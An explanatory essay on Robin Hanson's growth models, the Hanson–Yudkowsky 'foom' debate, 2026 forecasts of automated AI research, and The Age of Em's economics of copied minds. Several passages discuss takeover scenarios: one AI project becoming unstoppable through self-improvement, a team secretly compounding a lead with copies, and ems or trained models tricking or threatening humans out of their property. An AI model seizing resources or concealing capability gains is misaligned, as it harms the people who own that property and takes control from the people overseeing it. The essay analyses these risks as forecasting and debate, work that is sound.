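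Growth may not compound even in normal times. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that productivity, the output a country gets from given amounts of labor and capital, tends to rise in steps of constant size. A constant step is a shrinking percentage of a growing total, so if this pattern holds, steady exponential growth would be an anomaly and an explosion would be even more surprising.

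Growth modes and continuous acceleration have similar implications for AI. If the economy entered a mode in which it doubled every two weeks, and that mode lasted about nine doublings, as hunting did, another mode would be due within five months. Roodman notes that a series of such modes would also end in a singularity. In *A note on historical economic growth*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky treats Hanson's paper as the main alternative to continuous acceleration and finds the two forecasts qualitatively similar.

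The most useful part of this literature is probably its explanation of why growth accelerated. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, attributes the long acceleration to a loop in which more output supports more people, who have more ideas, which raise output again. The loop stopped when richer families began to have fewer children. Machine workers would restart it, because a richer economy could build more of them. This is the point of Hanson's growth model, and it doesn't depend on estimates of the population in 10,000 BC.

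### Would one project outrun the rest?

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky, who then shared the blog Overcoming Bias, argued for several weeks about how the next speedup would happen. Yudkowsky thought a single AI project might go from unimpressive to unstoppable in weeks or even hours, a scenario nicknamed "foom." Hanson thought this was unlikely. He expected growth to speed up enormously, but across the whole economy at once.

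Hanson's main argument is that most progress comes from many small improvements, and that even a big idea needs many small ones before it is worth much. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he supports this with two kinds of evidence. In every academic field, the few most cited papers account for a fairly small share of all citations, and the largest jumps in record locomotive speed since about 1800 make up a small part of the total gain. An innovator also depends on everyone else's improvements and gets them by trade or imitation. In 2008 Hanson asked readers to imagine a company, UberTool, that claims its tools are so good at improving one another that it will soon outgrow the world economy. Investors would be right to doubt this claim. Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, had a plan much like UberTool's in the 1960s. His inventions spread widely, but his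 laboratory did not take over any industry.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had not changed the most important part of the process, the thinking, which still took place in human brains that nobody could redesign. The same is true of all the economic history that Hanson cited. An AI that rewrites its own design would become a better designer, which would help it find the next improvement. Yudkowsky thought such a loop would either fizzle out or explode, because steady growth would require returns to diminish at just the right rate. He also doubted that rival projects could trade improvements, since part of one AI's mind might be useless in an AI with a different design.

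Yudkowsky is right that a growth rate measured on one process need not apply to another. For the same reason, he has little evidence about how fast returns to self-improvement diminish. Hanson's evidence is about innovation in general, and their disagreement was over whether self-improving software is an exception.

Carl Shulman raised an objection based on Hanson's own premises. Hanson thought that ems, his later word for uploaded human brains, would probably come before other human-level machines and would arrive through a race among many teams. He also expected the first ems to become far more efficient quite easily. Shulman pointed out that the first team to succeed could copy its own best engineers, run the copies faster than any human, and have them look for those efficiencies in secret. Each gain would let the team run more copies on the same hardware, so a small lead could become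 a very large one before the team sold anything. Cheap copying, the central assumption of Hanson's economics, makes this possible. Whether it happens depends on how long the team can keep its lead private, and on whether more engineers help when the team still has to wait for hardware or experiments.

### The dispute in late 2026

So far the leading labs are close together, as Hanson would have expected. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which had set a record on Epoch's index of benchmarks eight days earlier. Fable had beaten the previous record by five points. The index had been rising by about 14 points a year, so that lead equaled about four months of progress. However, public models are an imperfect guide. Axios reported the same month that both companies have internal models far more powerful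 than any they have released, and a lead of the kind Shulman described would be hidden there.

The feedback that Yudkowsky described has started, at least in a weak form. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites an internal Anthropic survey from April in which employees estimated, on average, that AI made them four times as productive at coding, up from 1.25 times seven months earlier. The forecasters assume that employees exaggerate. They also cite Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research, who estimated the speedup for all AI research labor at 1.7 times. The two figures can both be right, because someone who spends half the week coding and codes four times as fast does only 1.6 times as much work overall if the other half takes as long as before. This is the weak-link argument applied to a single laboratory, and it holds only until AI can do the other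 half too.

Forecasters disagree about when that will happen. Earlier in 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, about double the previous estimate. By November, the AI Futures Project's forecasters all thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a deliberate slowdown. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford, told Wiblin (2026) in July that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, though he did not rule one out. So the 2008 question is still open, but the speedup now appears in several labs at once, and Yudkowsky's scenario would require one of them to pull ahead later.

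### Measuring a takeoff by doubling times

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Like Hanson, he measured growth by how long the whole economy takes to double. He expected a slow takeoff because an AI good enough to transform the world should come after slightly worse ones that already have large effects.

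Hanson's forecasts fit Christiano's definition awkwardly. The economy in his main growth model grows 45% a year, so it never doubles within a year. The growth-modes paper, however, describes a fast takeoff. In Hanson's illustration, a mode with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks adds less than 0.4% to the world's growth rate in 2040 and 6% in 2041. If its effect keeps multiplying at that pace, output doubles within a year by about 2043, with no four-year doubling first. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether growth would be concentrated in one place, which Christiano's definition doesn't cover.

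Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which cites Hanson, makes a similar distinction. It assumes that AI abilities will not leap far ahead of the computing power and research effort behind them. It also allows that AI may take over the research, in which case progress could be smooth relative to the effort put in but still very fast in calendar time.

### Hanson's own dates

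Hanson has long expected machine intelligence to arrive much later than most AI researchers do. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that it was probably at least a century away, perhaps several. He based this on how lumpy progress is, meaning how much of it comes from single large breakthroughs. If one breakthrough at a random time could produce human-level AI, and the average wait were 200 years, the chance of it next year would be one in 200, which is high enough to justify preparing now. If human-level AI instead needs thousands of small advances, and researchers are perhaps halfway there, the chance of finishing in the next few years is far lower. He therefore thought it too early to put much effort into AI safety.

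To support his claim that the end was still far off, he said he would be very surprised if anyone with long and broad experience of AI thought they were almost there. That part of his argument now looks weak, given the 2026 forecasts.

A few years later, when GPT-3 was the best-known language model, Hanson's *When will computers be smarter than humans?* gave a median date of about 2150. He was "pretty sure" computers would not get there within thirty years and offered to bet on it. Once they did, he expected the economy to double every few months. His argument this time was simpler than the one from growth modes. A typical factory already produces as much value in a few months as it cost to build, so an economy that could make its workers in factories could double in about that time.

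His date comes from a different indicator, the share of the world's income that goes to AI, which was tiny and rising very slowly. He advised people to start worrying about their jobs when that share got high, and in May 2025 he was still arguing that no automation revolution had begun. His own growth models are a reason to distrust this indicator. The share rises as machines take over jobs if they do so gradually, but in the simplest version it jumps from 2% to 27% with no warning.

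## What would an economy of copied people be like?

Hanson's growth equations apply to any machine that can do a human job, so they don't describe who the machine workers are or how they live. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) explores the consequences of one kind of machine, the emulation or "em", which Hanson's 1994 essay called an upload. Each em starts with a particular person's memories, skills and habits, and making another takes only a blank computer.

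Ems depend on three technologies: cheap and highly parallel computers, brain scans fine enough to record individual cells and their connections, and models of how each type of cell turns the signals it receives into the signals it sends. Nobody needs to understand how the cells together produce thought. Hanson therefore expected ems before any other human-level AI, perhaps within a century, when he thought other approaches would be less than halfway to human abilities. He also thought the order in which the three technologies arrived mattered. If cheap computers came last, people would see the change coming and many groups could take part. If the cell models came last, the change could surprise people and start with only a few groups.

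### Training one lawyer and hiring a million

An employer who needs a thousand human lawyers has to pay, through their salaries, for a thousand legal educations, but an employer using ems can train one and copy it. Suppose, for illustration, that an em costs $10,000 a year to run, that training one as a lawyer costs $200,000, and that the training stays useful for 20 years. If we ignore interest, each copy has to earn its running cost plus its share of the training cost.

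| Copies of the trained em | Training cost per copy | Training cost per copy per year | Lowest yearly wage that covers costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| 10 | $20,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |
| 1,000 | $200 | $10 | $10,010 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.20 | $0.01 | $10,000.01 |

An em that is one of a thousand copies can work for about half the pay an uncopied em with the same education would need, and for far less than a human lawyer. As in the 1994 essay, competition from further copies keeps the copies from demanding higher pay.

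Copying also makes it worthwhile to search hard for the best worker. An investor could train 100 candidates for $20 million and copy only the winner. Spread over a million copies, the search adds $1 a year to the cost of each, while a winner who is just 1% more productive than the runner-up is worth about $100 a year more. Hanson therefore expects copies of the thousand most productive people to make up most of the workforce. On the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, he put the number at a few hundred. He calls the copies of one person a clan. He thinks ems would be about as elite as today's Olympic gold medalists and heads of state.

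Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once engineers have scanned about a thousand people who compete for jobs and found about a thousand useful ways to adjust their minds. In *Book review*, Bayesian Investor asked whether copied people would earn 50% more than subsistence or only 1% more. Hanson appears to have replied in a comment with a guess of 10%.

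Talent would no longer earn much of a premium, since a brilliant em is as easy to copy as a mediocre one. Hanson predicts that employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now, because lawyers would no longer cost much more than janitors. In *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* (2016), Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's at George Mason, agrees with the wage argument. He thinks Malthus's theory has failed badly for biological humans for centuries but fits a world where people can copy minds like software.

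Ems on these wages are poor, but they don't go hungry or fall ill, and they spend their leisure in luxurious virtual worlds. They work perhaps 12 hours of each day they experience. A typical em runs a thousand times faster than a human, but its labor is no cheaper as a result, because hardware costs rise in proportion to speed. Most of the work is done by "spurs," copies that start fresh in the morning and end or retire when the day's task is done. Using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three, but whatever a spur learns is lost.

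### A month to double

For most of the book, Hanson assumes that the em economy doubles every month, far faster than the 18-month doubling in the main example of his growth model. He bases this rate partly on the ratios between past growth modes and partly on an estimate of how fast factories could duplicate themselves. Some 3D printers can print about half of their own parts in three days. Such a printer could copy itself in a week if the other half took as long to make, or in five weeks if the other half took ten times longer.

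In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan calls this the craziest claim in the book. He expects hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning rules to natural resources, and points out that humans, working at human speed, would have to do any crucial task that ems did badly. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate. Caplan's own estimate rests on little besides a general distrust of fantastic claims, but his objection to the printer argument is good. For the whole economy to double in a month, its mines, power stations and chip factories would have to double too. The wage argument doesn't depend on such speed, because copies would compete wages down to the cost of hardware even if the economy took ten years to double.

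### What humans would live on

Humans in this world can't earn a living, but at the start they own everything. Hanson expects their wealth to grow quickly even as their share of the total shrinks. If the economy doubles every month, an investment that keeps pace with it multiplies by 4,096 in a year, so $1,000 becomes about $4 million. But Hanson acknowledges in his book that people without a stake in the em economy, or someone to support them, are "likely to starve" (quoted in Baum 2017, *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*).

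Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, thinks Hanson is too optimistic even about the owners, because ems far more capable than humans could trick or threaten them into giving up their property. Hanson answers this concern in the book by comparing humans to retirees. Workers today don't kill retirees and take their savings, partly because they have personal ties to them and partly because doing so would endanger the legal and financial system that everyone relies on. Ems would also retire eventually, so they would have reason to protect that system.

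Caplan replies that ems live through millennia in one human year. He calculates that if each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance in one human year would be around 40%. That requires about a hundred generations a year. At Hanson's typical em speed, with 25 years to a generation, there would be forty generations a year and the chance would be 18%, which is still alarming for an era that Hanson expects to last a year or two. But the calculation assumes that the danger grows with the time ems experience, when it might depend more on wars and crashes in the outside world.

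Hanson has proposed a form of insurance for people who own nothing but their ability to work. A financial firm would take shares in, say, a global index fund and split each one into two claims. One becomes a full share if robots take most jobs by a certain date, and the other becomes a full share if they don't. Hanson suggests defining the event as a fall in labor force participation from above 35% to below 10% in less than ten years. Workers would buy the first kind of claim, and investors who doubt the event will happen would buy the second. If traders put the chance at 5%, and the fund would be worth the same either way, a $100 share would split into claims worth $5 and $95. Since the shares already exist, nobody has to promise a payout they might be unable to afford. The prices of the claims would also give a running estimate of the risk.

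By Hanson's estimate, a worker who earns $30,000 and faces a 1% risk each year would pay about $300 a year for a payout of one year's wages. Invested at 5%, that payout would yield $1,500 a year, far too little to live on, though it would be plenty if economic growth sped up as much as Hanson expects. The claims would not be triggered if jobs disappeared over fifteen years, or if people kept working for a tenth of their old wages. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the insured would still have to live in a society damaged by mass unemployment, and Hanson answered that the damage would be smaller if more people had insurance. Regulations may prevent firms from selling such claims to workers, and Hanson says he has not yet persuaded anyone who worries about AI to pursue the idea.

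The insurance protects only people who can afford the premiums and whose courts will enforce the contract. Someone with no savings or pension fund in a poor country would gain little from it and would have to depend on charity or redistribution.

### Too much detail?

The book also covers em swearing, city cooling systems and the earthquake resistance of em buildings. Baum admires its breadth but finds some of the reasoning strained. For example, Hanson cites an article about the size of Amazon's data centers as evidence that ems would gather in large cities. Baum also suspects that long passages on prediction markets, an old interest of Hanson's, describe the society Hanson would like to have today.

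Caplan's most damaging criticism concerns which humans get copied. Hanson often reasons that ems will do what people do because they are copies of people, yet he also expects employers to choose them from a tiny fraction of humanity. Caplan asks why employers wouldn't pick the most docile workaholics. If they did, much of what Hanson infers from ordinary human behavior would be wrong, though Caplan acknowledges that such ems would also be unlikely to seize anyone's property. He adds that owners could motivate ems with pain. Hanson had written in the book that employers in advanced industries hardly ever use pain today, which suggests it doesn't work well. Caplan replies that free workers would quit, while Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't quit and worked hard out of fear.

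In *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote a 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, is more sympathetic to the book's detail. He notes that each added detail makes a story more convincing and less likely to be true. But he reads the book as one worked example from the middle of a range of possible futures, which others can vary to find out which assumptions matter. Hanson put the chance of his exact scenario at much less than one in a thousand, but he expected his analysis to be useful in at least 30% of futures where his key assumptions hold, and in at least 10% of all futures. Taken at face value, these figures imply that he gave the assumptions roughly a one-in-three chance.

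Sandberg considers the economics of copying much more robust than the sociology. He argues that if capital can turn almost directly into labor, the economy will probably grow radically, whether the workers are ems or some other kind of AI.

### Are ems still likely to come first?

On his podcast, Jim Rutt objected that software designed from scratch would not inherit human limits, such as a working memory of about seven items, so it would outperform ems if it arrived first. Hanson replied that as long as ems are best at a substantial fraction of tasks, his scenario would apply to those jobs, with other automation in the background. He also doubted that the software would arrive first. AI researchers he had asked typically said that their subfield had come 5% to 10% of the way to human level in 20 years, which implies that human level is another two to four centuries away.

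AI has since moved much faster than that, and brain emulation has not caught up. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain announced the largest complete brain map so far in *A connectomics milestone*. It maps the brain of a male fruit fly, which has over 166,000 neurons. A human brain has 86 billion, about 500,000 times as many. Mapping costs have fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to roughly $100 for recent zebrafish larvae, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

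Computers are the furthest along of Hanson's three technologies. Research groups have already run highly simplified simulations at close to the scale of a human brain, but they lack the data to make them realistic. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has yet recorded every signal from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, and that researchers don't know which biological details an emulation needs.

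In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Its video shows a virtual fly walking, grooming and eating alongside a running model of about 140,000 simplified neurons. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the brain model only sends a few simple commands, such as "turn" or "groom," to a virtual body that other software has already trained to carry them out. The model barely learns, if at all, and the team chose many of the links between brain and body by hand. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026) points out that a short script telling the body to groom when dusty and eat when it touches sugar would produce much the same video. Two weeks later, The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* described how Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington had trained a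 network based on a worm's wiring to move a virtual fly's body, which suggests that lifelike movement is poor evidence that the brain model is right.

The most optimistic dates for a human emulation are in the 2040s. Max Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report, estimates the late 2040s and a cost of tens of billions of dollars, but allows for an error of 20 to 50 years. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026) adds that such an emulation would probably be of a generic brain that can't form new memories, so it would be useless as a copy of a skilled lawyer. The paper also estimates that running a human emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, at up to five times human speed. At top speed, each hour of thought would cost $4,000 to $16,000. If the cost halved every two years, as computer prices do in Hanson's growth example, it would take 13 to 17 years to reach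 $40, and trained AI is already far cheaper.

In the article where he predicted human-level AI in about 2150, Hanson still guessed that ems were "a bit more likely" than language models to get there first. That now looks like a bad guess. His reply to Rutt doesn't justify it, because it requires ems to be the best choice for a large share of jobs, and at these prices they might not be the best choice for any.

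### What carries over to trained models

The copying example fits trained models at least as well as ems. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over every copy that runs. How far the price of the copies' labor then falls depends on competition. In Hanson's scenario, copies of about a thousand people bid against one another. If only two or three companies owned models that could do a certain job, they might charge just under the human wage. Human pay would then fall more slowly, and the companies would collect much of the gain.

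As in the growth model, it makes little difference to output whether the workers are free or owned. But an em has a life outside work. It can want leisure, refuse to be copied, or trust its clan more than its employer. Hanson uses evidence about human workers to predict how it will bargain. There is much less reason to expect this evidence to apply to a language model, even one that sounds human. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions well. But if asked about a childhood event that isn't in the diary, it will probably make up a memory, whereas an emulation would remember the event or say that it couldn't.

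Hanson's argument that human property would be safe is also weaker for trained models. He expected ems to respect human property because they would have human friends, rely on the same courts and want a secure retirement. A trained model has no retirement to save for, so whether it respects human property would depend on its training and the people who control it.
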